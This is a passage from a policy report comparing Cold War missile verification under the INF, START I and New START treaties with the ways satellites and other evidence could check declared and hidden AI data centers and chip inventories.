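Samuel also reported an intelligence assessment that the United States had only about a 20 percent chance of detecting an illegally deployed SS-20. How strongly this supports the critics depends on how the Soviet Union would have hidden the missiles. If it had scattered ten missiles, each with an independent 20 percent chance of being found, the chance of missing all ten would be 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. If it had instead put 300 missiles in five depots, each with the same chance of being found, the chance of missing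 the whole stock would be 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. Storing missiles together would make them easier to hide but of little use until crews moved them out.

### Nitze's answer

Paul Nitze, a senior arms control adviser to Reagan, conceded that the Soviet Union could hide an SS-20. In a speech on December 15, 1987, he said that only inspections anywhere, with no right of refusal, offered any hope of preventing this. But he argued that the Soviet Union could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain the bases to support them without being detected, and that a force that could do none of these things would not be militarily significant.

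This followed from his view of what verification was for. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, quotes Nitze's definition of "effective verification", which required the United States to be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. By this standard, a few missing missiles did not make a treaty unverifiable.

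Carlucci told senators much the same. His predecessor, Caspar Weinberger, said he did not know whether the Soviet Union had 200 extra missiles, but agreed with experts who thought hidden missiles would soon become unreliable.

The argument is persuasive over years, but much less so over a few months. A missile hidden the week after the treaty took effect would presumably still have worked, and neither Carlucci nor Weinberger gave a date by which it would have stopped working. Crews who trained legally on the SS-25 might also have kept some of the skills they needed for the SS-20.

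It was weaker still for START I. The INF Treaty was a ban, so after the last declared SS-20 was gone, any test or exercise with one would have been a violation. START I allowed a certain number of SS-25s, whose crews could test and train openly, and a hidden SS-25 would have benefited from that activity. Nitze recognized part of the problem in the same speech when he said that START would need broader inspections because it limited missiles instead of banning them.

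The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence also objected, in its 1992 report on START I, that a country might break a treaty for reasons that had little to do with rational military planning as Americans understood it. The committee thought the Soviet biological weapons program showed that the Russian military might be able to continue a violation, perhaps against the wishes of civilian leaders. Secretary of State James Baker also set a stricter standard for START I than Nitze's definition, saying that verification should reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

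The Senate had to decide on the INF Treaty before anyone could test the estimates. The Senate's *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1989) records 15 closed hearings, a review of more than 250 intelligence documents and a classified report of 350 pages. Pentagon witnesses discussed how much cheating would be militarily significant, though the public report gives no number. The committee obtained clearer rights to inspect SS-25s leaving Votkinsk and a promise of money for better intelligence collection.

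### What the inspectors found

American inspectors began checking the Soviet data in July 1988. They had 60 days to visit 133 Soviet facilities and verify all the data in the memorandum, according to an official of their agency in a National Academies Press volume. After three months of inspections, the agency's director, Roland Lajoie, said his teams left each base confident that the missile count was correct. The Los Angeles Times' *A Changing Relationship* reported that the Soviet data was more complete than what American intelligence had already gathered.

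The Soviet Union destroyed its last SS-20 in May 1991. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (2019) gives the total as 654, four more than the 650 in press reports. The difference may be due to rounding, or to the Soviet Union's correction of some errors in its data in the summer of 1988, which Hafemeister notes. By June 1, 1991, both countries had finished destroying the weapons the treaty covered, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*.

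The destruction proved that at least 654 SS-20s had existed, so the original CIA and State Department estimate had been at least 54 too low. The destruction could not prove that there were no others. If the DIA had been right, 346 to 546 missiles were still missing.

The evidence against a hidden force of that size is indirect but fairly strong. In March 1993, more than a year after the Soviet Union broke up, the US government sent Congress a report on Soviet compliance. Hafemeister, a former Senate staff member who had helped draft the request for it, lists the six INF violations in it, and none was a secret stock of SS-20s. Most were procedural:

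- Crews had moved missiles on their launchers nearly 200 times when the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet Union had reported these journeys itself.
- Inspectors found two shorter-range SS-12 missiles at a base from which they should have been removed.
- Some SS-20s had stood briefly outside the boundaries of two destruction sites, which the parties then redrew.
- For ten days in March 1990, Soviet officials stopped the Americans from X-raying missiles leaving Votkinsk, until the two sides agreed on new procedures.

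The most likely explanation is that the DIA had assumed too many spare missiles. The declared force had about 1.5 missiles per launcher, using the Pentagon's figure of 441 launchers. The Soviet Union destroyed 509 SS-20 launchers, presumably including some that were not deployed. Using that figure, the ratio was 1.3.

### The SS-23s in Eastern Europe

The treaty's most serious data problem concerned a different missile, the shorter-range SS-23. The Soviet Union declared and destroyed 239 of them. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was eliminating SS-23s of its own. American officials then learned that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had a total of 72, or 23 percent of the 311 SS-23s then known to have existed.

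The treaty required each party to eliminate "its" missiles, and none of the three countries was a party. The Soviet Union said it had transferred the missiles before the treaty entered into force in June 1988. This did not fully resolve the American concern, because the United States read the treaty as barring transfers from the date of signature, six months earlier.

In September 1991 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that the Soviet Union had run an undisclosed program of cooperation with the three countries and had negotiated in bad faith. But the agency found only a narrow, "probable" violation, which was that the Soviet Union had not properly eliminated the reentry vehicles associated with the missiles. By then the German, Czech and Slovak governments had indicated they would destroy their missiles, while Bulgaria had made conflicting statements.

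American negotiators had never asked about such arrangements, partly because, according to Hafemeister, they did not want to discuss a similar one of their own. West Germany owned Pershing 1-A missiles whose warheads the United States controlled. The Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit* lists 72 of them, the same number as the SS-23s. West Germany gave them up in parallel with the treaty, and the data base did not explicitly mention them.

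The case partly supports both sides of the earlier argument. The critics were right that American intelligence could miss dozens of mobile missiles. Three Soviet-allied armies had held SS-23s without the United States noticing, although Nitze had expected training and support to give a hidden force away. But 72 shorter-range missiles did not change the military balance in Europe, and Hafemeister does not consider any of the INF violations militarily significant.

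### Disputes over SALT II and START I

Critics made a similar charge about SALT II. A 1984 list of alleged violations in the Congressional Record, reproduced in a CIA file, includes the covert deployment of 100 to 200 SS-16 mobile ICBMs at the Plesetsk test range. The Soviet declaration of June 1979 had listed 1,398 ICBM launchers, all fixed. If the missiles were already deployed with launchers by then, the declared total was 7 to 14 percent too low.

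The charge was complicated by the fact that SALT II did not count launchers used only for testing. Analysts who saw SS-16 equipment at the Plesetsk test range would also have had to show that it belonged to an operational force. In 1985 Helms went further and asked Reagan whether the CIA was ignoring Soviet deception over the SALT II data base as a whole. Hafemeister names a radar at Krasnoyarsk and the SS-25, a new type of missile, as the clearest violations in the 1993 compliance report, and neither involved a false number in the 1979 data.

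Many of the other SALT disputes ended in private discussion. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* argued that the Standing Consultative Commission had resolved most of them to both sides' satisfaction until the Reagan administration undermined it.

In a dispute over nuclear tests, an estimate alone led to an accusation. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited the size of underground explosions, which American analysts estimated from seismic waves, correcting for geological differences between the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk and the American one in Nevada. Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on the subject, recalls that in 1987 the correction was much too low, which made Soviet tests look larger than they were. American agencies split three to three on whether the Soviet Union had probably broken the treaty, and Reagan sided with those who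 thought it had. In 1988 Americans took measurements at Semipalatinsk, and in 1990 President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge.

Most of the START I data disputes that reached the joint commission ended with a correction, a marking or an agreed explanation, but the larger question of stored missiles did not. In 1992 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence asked that hidden mobile missiles remain an important intelligence target.

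North Korea's 1992 nuclear declaration led to a much sharper confrontation. North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, and their chemical makeup pointed to several operations over a longer period. American satellite images also showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste, which might have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had made. The IAEA demanded access to the sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and the next month announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The samples had shown that the declaration was wrong, but nobody could establish the correct figure without access to the waste.

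### Telling the causes apart

A mismatch has three main causes, each of which calls for different evidence: a false declaration, a poor estimate, or different definitions. To show that a declaration is false, an observer needs to find an object that the owner left out even though the rules clearly covered it on the date of the list. Analysts can often identify a poor estimate by checking its assumptions, such as the number of spare missiles per launcher or the correction for local rock. If the two sides could look at the same complete inventory and still report different totals, their definitions differ, and more photographs will not resolve the mismatch.

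The size of the gap does not reliably indicate which of these caused it. The DIA's estimate for the SS-20 was hundreds of missiles above the declared number, probably because of a bad assumption. For the SS-23s, there was no mismatch to investigate, because American analysts did not know about the 72 missiles either.

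## Who was allowed to see the data, and what was lost when the exchanges ended?

START I gave its member governments much more data than it let them publish. Outside analysts could still get a detailed list of each country's forces twice a year, about three months late. Under New START, the regular public releases shrank to a few totals, and the United States and Russia have not exchanged lists since 2023.

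### What the public could see under START I

Article VIII(6) of *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* let either side publish all the memorandum's September 1990 data and the photographs. It barred the release of coordinates and site diagrams unless both sides agreed, and left the release of newer data to later consultations. Officials who needed the information for their work on the treaty could see all of it.

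In May 1994, the parties agreed on the rules for newer data. The U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002) sorts notifications by when a government could make their contents public.

| Information | When a government could publish it |
|---|---|
| Data and photographs from 1990 | At any time |
| Six-month updates, new silos, destroyed weapons, completed journeys of stored missiles | After three months |
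| Relocations and dispersals of mobile launchers | After three months, unless the owner objected |
| Reports of unique identifiers, accidental losses, requests for cooperative displays | Not at all |
| Coordinates and site diagrams | Only if both sides agreed |

The rules give no reasons for these choices, but some are easy to guess. Publishing a request for a display would have shown which base the other side had doubts about. A three-month delay made the reported position of a mobile launcher nearly useless for targeting, and the owner could extend the delay if it was still worried.

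The secrecy about coordinates is harder to explain. According to FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Related Agreements*, the locations of American facilities were normally unclassified, but the Soviet Union wanted to keep its own from the public. Secrecy did not protect Soviet silos from American missiles, since the American government had the coordinates. It might have kept the coordinates from other countries, although any country with good satellites could have found a silo field for itself. Site diagrams were also kept from the public because they included coordinates. The Senate received copies of both the coordinates and the diagrams.

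### What outsiders learned from the July 2009 list

The American government gave the full lists to people who asked for them but did not publish them, apparently because Russia objected. Hans Kristensen, who tracked nuclear forces for the Federation of American Scientists, described this practice in *New START Data Exchange* (2011). The list for July 1, 2009, the last before START I expired, became available in early October.

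Anyone who compared it with the January list could see several changes in the Russian force:

- Russia had nine fewer SS-18 missiles and two fewer SS-19s. At ten and six attributed warheads each, these removals took 102 warheads off the Russian total.
- It had 49 Topol-M missiles in silos, one fewer than in January. The list also showed a Topol-M at the Votkinsk factory, so the missing one had probably gone back for repair.
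- It had moved one Tupolev-160 bomber from the operational category to the test category.
- Nine SS-25 launchers had left one of the garrisons at Teykovo, a base for road-mobile missiles. This suggested that Russia was making room there for a newer missile.

From the full list, an outsider could tell which weapons Russia was retiring and which it had moved or reclassified, and could make a reasonable guess about what it would deploy next. The national totals would have shown only that the force had shrunk.

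### Six numbers

The private exchange was at least as useful under New START as under START I. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes an extensive data base listing the weapons' numbers, types and locations. Every missile and bomber also had a unique identifier, whereas START I had required one only for mobile ICBMs.

The public got much less data. Article VII of New START let each government publish data about its own weapons. Without the other's agreement, it could publish only three totals for the other side: deployed missiles and bombers, their warheads, and all launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

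After the first exchange in early 2011, an American official told Kristensen that all the data was classified and that even general numbers might never be released. In May, three former officials joined the Federation of American Scientists in asking both governments to keep publishing warhead numbers and locations. The officials were Linton Brooks, the former chief American START negotiator; William Perry, a former defense secretary; and Jack Matlock, a former ambassador to Moscow.

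The first release, in June, contained six numbers, three for each country. They showed that Russia had fewer deployed missiles and bombers than in 2009 but not which types it had cut, as Kristensen complained in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*. He argued that leaving out this detail would make other nuclear powers more uncertain and harder to bring into future treaties.

By the next release, Russia's deployed missiles and bombers had fallen from 521 in February 2011 to 516 in September, while its deployed warheads had risen from 1,537 to 1,566, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2011). Russia might have loaded a submarine that had been in overhaul, or replaced single-warhead missiles with new ones that carried several, and the totals fit either explanation.

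Russian reluctance seems to have been the main reason for releasing less data. Kristensen reported that the United States had accepted a Russian demand, made during the negotiations, to stop releasing Russia's data. Other governments, independent analysts and legislators without access to the private lists lost a way to check what officials told them. The two governments could still fairly argue that the treaty was meant to keep them informed about each other, which the private lists continued to do.

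Late in 2011 the United States resumed publishing a detailed account of its forces. The Federation of American Scientists compared it with a satellite image of the submarine base at Bangor, Washington, taken on August 20, twelve days before the date of the data. The image showed one submarine in dry dock at the base and what looked like another missile submarine at a nearby shipyard, but the data did not show two completely empty submarines on the west coast. Either the navy had loaded one in the meantime, or the submarine at the shipyard belonged to the base in Georgia.

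Russia published nothing similar, so the July 2009 list is the last detailed official account of Russian forces that the public has seen.

### How the exchange ended

The exchange broke down in stages. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Fortune (2023), and did not resume. In August 2022 Russia formally suspended them, arguing that American travel restrictions after Russia's invasion of Ukraine prevented Russian inspectors from working. *New START Treaty*, from the nonprofit security group Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), traces the next steps.

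On February 21, 2023, President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. His defense ministry promised to stay within the treaty's limits and to keep announcing missile test launches. But Russia stopped sending the six-month updates and the notifications about its forces, so its last regular update was presumably for September 1, 2022.

The United States called Russia's suspension unlawful and said in March that it would stop sharing its data. By June it was withholding its six-month update, notifications about the status and location of its weapons, and telemetry from missile tests. Washington lost no information by doing this, since Russia had already stopped sending any, but Moscow no longer received the U.S. data either.

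Between those two announcements, in May, the United States voluntarily published its totals, including 1,419 deployed warheads. The Moscow Times (2023) quotes the State Department's explanation that openness reduces the chance of "misperception, miscalculation and costly arms competitions." The totals gave Russia some information but no locations, and Russia could not send inspectors to check them.

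New START expired on February 5, 2026, ending its bans on interfering with the other side's satellites and on deliberate concealment, as well as its limits on weapons. Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded that week, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

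Little seems to have come of this. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Washington had not taken up the Russian offer because it wanted a better agreement that included China. Kommersant's source said there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. By late September the Kremlin's spokesman was saying that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

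On November 19, Putin, President Donald Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted that their statement set out no steps toward limits, and the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that it gave no timetable. Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it would join arms control talks, which may be a sign of movement.

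### What satellites can establish without a declaration

Satellites can still count silos, submarines and bombers well. But when the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence expressed confidence in such counts in 1992, it assumed that existing practices would continue, and either side may now change those practices without violating New START.

The first New START totals provided some evidence of how well outsiders can estimate forces without a current declaration. Kristensen compared the totals with his organization's estimate of Russian forces, made without any Russian list newer than July 2009. The estimate of deployed missiles and bombers was 534 against a declared 521, an error of about 2.5 percent. The estimate of warheads on missiles was off by 122 from a declared 1,461, or about 8 percent. The analysts also used other public information and started from a detailed list less than two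 years old, so the comparison did not test satellites alone. Intelligence agencies have much better sources. The larger error for warheads is still to be expected, since they are hidden inside the missiles.

The loss of notifications has probably hurt the tracking of mobile missiles most. Russia used to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the Votkinsk factory and then report its arrival, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Analysts could plan satellite coverage around the departure and then look for the missile at its destination. New START had no permanent monitors at the factory gate, so without notifications analysts have to catch the shipment by chance or infer it from other intelligence. Undetected missiles accumulate from year to year.

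Russia's own figures give an idea of how quickly a declared warhead total can go out of date. The table shows how far each total in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's chronology was from the March 2014 figure.

| Date of data | Deployed Russian warheads | Difference from March 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 1,512 | 0 |
| September 2014 | 1,643 | +131 |
| March 2015 | 1,582 | +70 |
| September 2015 | 1,648 | +136 |
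| March 2016 | 1,735 | +223 |
| September 2016 | 1,796 | +284 |
| March 2017 | 1,765 | +253 |
| September 2017 | 1,561 | +49 |
| February 2018 | 1,444 | −68 |

An analyst who relied on the March 2014 figure in September 2016 would have missed 284 warheads, or 16 percent of the true total. A year later the same figure would have been only 49 too low. Because the error did not grow steadily, an analyst cannot judge how wrong a declaration is from its age alone. The number of deployed missiles and bombers varied less. From March 2014 to September 2015 it stayed between 498 and 528, a range of about 6 percent.

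In December 2026, Russia's last regular data update is a little over four years old. The START I data was about as old when that treaty entered into force, but the parties exchanged new data within 30 days and began inspections within months. Now no new update is due, and Russia no longer has to stay under the New START limit of 1,550 deployed warheads.

The biggest uncertainty is how many warheads each side has added to missiles it already had. Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, reports that Gennady Gatilov, Russia's representative to the United Nations in Geneva, complained in July that Washington had confirmed it was ready to add warheads this way. American submarine missiles could have room for many more. In 2011 Kristensen estimated that 288 Trident II missiles carried about 1,152 warheads, or four each. START I had attributed eight to each missile, so the same 288 could have carried 2,304.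 Russian analysts would have seen no change in the number of submarines or launch tubes.

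## What could satellites confirm about a declared AI data center?

Satellite images can confirm that a declared AI data center exists, when it was built and roughly how much power it can use. They do not show which chips are inside, how many there are or what they are computing, much as they could not show the warheads inside missiles.

### What is visible from above

An AI data center produces so much heat that its cooling equipment usually has to stand outdoors, on the roof or beside the building. From above, this equipment looks like rows of boxes with fans on top. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a guide to how the research group tracks AI data centers, lists cooling equipment as one of three features that together distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories. The other two are backup generators, which stand in rows along the building, and a substation, which connects the site to the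 electricity grid.

Most of these features are recognizable in images with 50-centimeter pixels, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Counting the small fans on some cooling units requires pixels smaller than 30 centimeters. American spy satellites had a resolution of roughly 50 centimeters by 1970. Anyone can now buy such images for about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer.

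The signs of an AI data center that satellites can see vary by country and company. Chinese substations are often indoors. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as owners fit more power into the same space.

Satellites can follow construction more easily than operation because construction changes a large area of ground in a predictable order, from clearing and foundations to the steel frame, the roof and finally the cooling and power equipment. In October 2024 the company Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt (MW) data center at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, and a satellite image from the day before confirmed this. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 showed unfinished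 foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that the company may have meant something else by "steel structures." START I reduced this kind of ambiguity by defining the stage at which a new silo began to count.

Analysts can also count outdoor equipment against a legal limit. Gas turbines are large and stand in the open, so counting them is much like counting silos. In Memphis, Tennessee, the AI company xAI had permits for 15 turbines at its first Colossus data center, but photographs taken from an airplane showed 35 there by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extras, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

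Signs that a site is running are fainter. Epoch AI's analysts look for water vapor above cooling towers, parked cars, and colored ghost images around fans, which indicate that the blades are turning. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that a working data center may also stay within a narrow temperature range all day. SatVu sells thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 meters and claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that they show when a new site starts up or when only part of it is drawing power. Such images could expose an owner who declared an idle site as a working one, but not one who lied about the site's purpose.

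### From cooling fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment. An analyst first identifies the type of cooling unit, counts its fans and measures them. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of products, converts these measurements into the amount of heat each unit can remove. The analyst then calculates the power available to the computing equipment, or IT power:

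IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Dividing by the overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. To get the peak power of the whole site, the analyst multiplies IT power by 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for others, unless evidence supports a different figure.

The method can be very accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the water flow through the towers, which converts to about 212 MW. But the result depends on identifying the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook another kind of cooling unit for cooling towers and got 1,500 MW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

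According to Epoch AI, product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. Where analysts had another figure for comparison, such as one based on a known number of chips, the model's estimates ranged from 77 to 118 percent of that figure. Epoch AI had adjusted the model partly to fit these figures, so it may be less accurate at new sites. A further analysis found that an estimate of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

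In the United States, public documents can narrow the range of power estimates. Diesel generators need air quality permits, which usually list their number and capacity. At the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, six estimates put the total power of each building between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Analysts checking a secretive government's declaration would have fewer such documents, so their estimates would probably have a larger error.

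### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how the method works with fewer documents. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, describe three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. They excluded the northern zone because it had far fewer cooling towers than the others. AI servers tend to use more than ten times the industry average power for the same space, so the northern buildings probably did not hold many powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones had enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

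That figure was an upper limit, because only three of the four buildings showed signs of operation and a reported 76 percent of the racks in the wider Horinger area were occupied. After adjusting for both, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the current IT power at 170 MW. The images did not show the empty racks, just as a photograph of a closed silo does not show whether it holds a missile.

The images did not show the chips either. Cottier and Bye inferred these from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that each chip went into use four months after it was sold. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 Ascend 910Bs. To compare these with American chips, they converted them to "H100-equivalents," a unit based on the performance of Nvidia's H100 chip. Their estimate for Horinger was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

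The top of that interval is almost four times the bottom, so it would be of little use for checking an exact declaration. It is still narrow enough to show that Horinger has far less computing capacity than the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. If the figure for Colossus 2 is exact, the interval for Horinger runs from about 3 to 12 percent.

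The dates are uncertain too. Epoch AI judged that one Horinger building was not yet running at full capacity on March 5, 2026, but was operational by May 12, so it could have started at any time in those 68 days. Such gaps matter more for data centers than they did for missile fields because computing capacity grows so quickly. Horinger's grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026.

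### Checking a declaration of 500,000 chips

Suppose a government declares 500,000 Ascend 910C chips at one site. Epoch AI's estimates for Horinger, 170 MW for 113,000 chips, imply about 1.5 kilowatts (kW) of IT power for each chip, including its share of the servers and network. The declared site should therefore need:

500,000 × 1.5 kW = 750 MW

With the multiplier of 1.4 for cooling and other overheads, the whole site would draw up to 1,050 MW. Suppose analysts count the cooling units and also get 750 MW of IT power. The declaration would then fit the images, but so would declarations of many other chip counts.

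| Accuracy of the power estimate | Number of chips that would fit |
|---|---|
| Within 20 percent | 400,000–600,000 |
| Between 77 and 118 percent of the true value, as in Epoch AI's comparisons | 424,000–649,000 |
| Within a factor of 1.4, as in about 80 percent of cases | 357,000–700,000 |
| Within a factor of two, as product specifications allow | 250,000–1,000,000 |

The estimate can be off by a factor of up to 1.4, so the owner could have 200,000 undeclared chips in the same buildings without contradicting the images. Those chips would equal about 150,000 H100s, almost twice Horinger's current capacity. By contrast, American intelligence had "virtual certainty" in 1992 about the number of missiles deployed in silos.

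Even a perfect power measurement would not show which chips were inside. Epoch AI expects Horinger's next building to hold Ascend 950 chips, and its projections imply that each would use about 1.8 kW. A site with 750 MW could run about 420,000 of these instead of 500,000 of the declared chips. By Epoch AI's measure of performance, the site would then have little more than half the declared computing capacity.

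A national total might be easier to check than a single site, since some errors would cancel. If a country had ten sites of equal size and analysts estimated each to within 20 percent, the error in the total would be only about 6 percent (20 ÷ √10), as long as the errors were independent. But the errors might all come from the same wrong assumption, such as one about how much power each chip uses, and then they would not cancel. The Defense Intelligence Agency's high estimate of Soviet SS-20s was probably wrong for this reason.

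Power also reveals little about who is using the chips. AI companies often rent chips from cloud companies under secret terms, so Epoch AI sometimes does not know which company is using a site it has otherwise analyzed in detail.

### Large undeclared campuses

Analysts also have to look for sites that are missing from a declaration. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite imagery poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, and Epoch AI's searches often begin with a tip. For example, after reading news reports that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana.

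By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI prioritizes large sites, and most of the sites in its database are in the United States, so the remaining capacity is not necessarily hidden.

Software can search satellite images for data centers without a tip about where to look. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports results from a program that Joshua Clymer developed in 2025 to do this. It identified every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. This was only one test, but the cutoff makes sense physically, because a 10 MW AI data center typically needs cooling towers or other large cooling equipment, even though it can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3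 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so one on a 2,000-square-meter building stands out.

Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Less efficient chips would be easier to find because they would need more power for the same computing capacity, about 21 MW at Horinger's ratio of power to performance.

As chips improve, more computing capacity will also fit below the cutoff. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and Epoch AI has found that the record for computing capacity doubles every seven. These rates imply that the largest sites get about 40 percent more computing capacity per megawatt each year. If smaller sites improve at the same pace, in about two years a hidden 10 MW site could hold twice as much computing capacity as it could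 now.

Large campuses are the closest equivalent to silo fields, because both require construction that is hard to hide. But while an analyst can be fairly sure what an undeclared silo is for, an undeclared building with heavy cooling and a steady power supply might be a cryptocurrency mine. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 such mines in the United States, some with capacities up to 500 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Analysts also have less time to detect a data center. Companies have built some of the largest in under two years, while Perry estimated in 1977 that an ICBM took four to eight years to develop and deploy.

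### Small and dispersed sites

A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. One with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioners. The number of places to check also grows quickly as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

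These sites resemble mobile missile launchers, but satellites had more chances to see the launchers. Crews had to take them out for exercises, and START I let each side ask the other to display them. A container of chips can run for years without leaving its warehouse.

A government that spreads hidden chips across many sites is more likely to lose some of them but less likely to lose them all, as with scattered SS-20s. Suppose it hides 10,000 H100-equivalents in 100 containers, and each container has an independent 2 percent chance of being found in a year, perhaps through an informant or a sales record. The chance of finding at least one is then 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. Training a large model across many small sites is also difficult, although Koopmanschap and Barten expect methods that need less communication between chips to make it easier.

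### Underground and underwater halls

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a government could hide 100,000 H100 chips on the seabed. Such a cluster would need about 150 MW and could fit in 75 to 100 sealed pods.

Heat released into coastal water would probably not reveal a hidden cluster. According to one calculation, even at 200 MW, a current of about 0.17 meters per second would limit warming to 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. Coastal currents are usually much faster. In calm water, such as a lake, 150 MW could warm the surface by 0.7°C to 2.4°C, so a government trying to hide a cluster would have reason to avoid calm water.

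Construction and repairs would be easier to detect. Only about 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can handle the heavy power cables that the cluster would need. Analysts can track these ships by their radio transponders and use radar satellites to look for any whose transponders have been switched off.

Large training runs also need constant maintenance. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions increased in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour. The owner would have to install a lot of spare equipment or keep sending ships to the site.

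Teague and colleagues concluded that underground halls and data centers disguised as ordinary industrial buildings were more likely ways to evade a treaty. In a disused mine, technicians could easily reach the chips, and the owner could present the construction as mining work. Scher and Thiergart suggest using geophysical sensors, which intelligence agencies already use to look for underground construction.

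Unlike a hidden stock of missiles, a hidden data center would need continuous power and would have to release heat somewhere, even if it were underground. Analysts could look for signs of both. Koopmanschap and Barten still think a determined government might hide a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents. They consider 100,000 difficult to hide but do not rule it out.

Koopmanschap and Barten also use production figures to derive a rough limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That limit is very loose, since a million H100s would have almost as much computing capacity as Colossus 2.

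### Chips inside ordinary data centers

A government might hide AI servers in an ordinary data center instead of a secret building. Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. Judging by the extra cooling towers at Horinger, this seems too pessimistic for a building full of AI servers, but it may be right for one with only a few.

The owner of a conventional data center with 50 MW of IT power could replace a fifth of its servers, measured by power use, with AI chips. The 10 MW this frees would run about 6,700 chips at 1.5 kW each. The building's total power and cooling would not change, so new satellite images would look like the old ones. Twenty such sites would hold about 133,000 chips, more than Epoch AI estimates are operating at Horinger.

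Checking chips by satellite is most like checking stored missiles, but it is harder in one respect, because a chip can be used where it is installed. A crew had to load a stored missile onto a launcher before firing it, which gave satellites another chance to see it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) therefore suggests combining images with inspections of suspect sites and information from companies that supply data center equipment. It also proposes checking the design of AI data centers for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear facilities.

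## What could a declared AI chip inventory borrow from these data bases?

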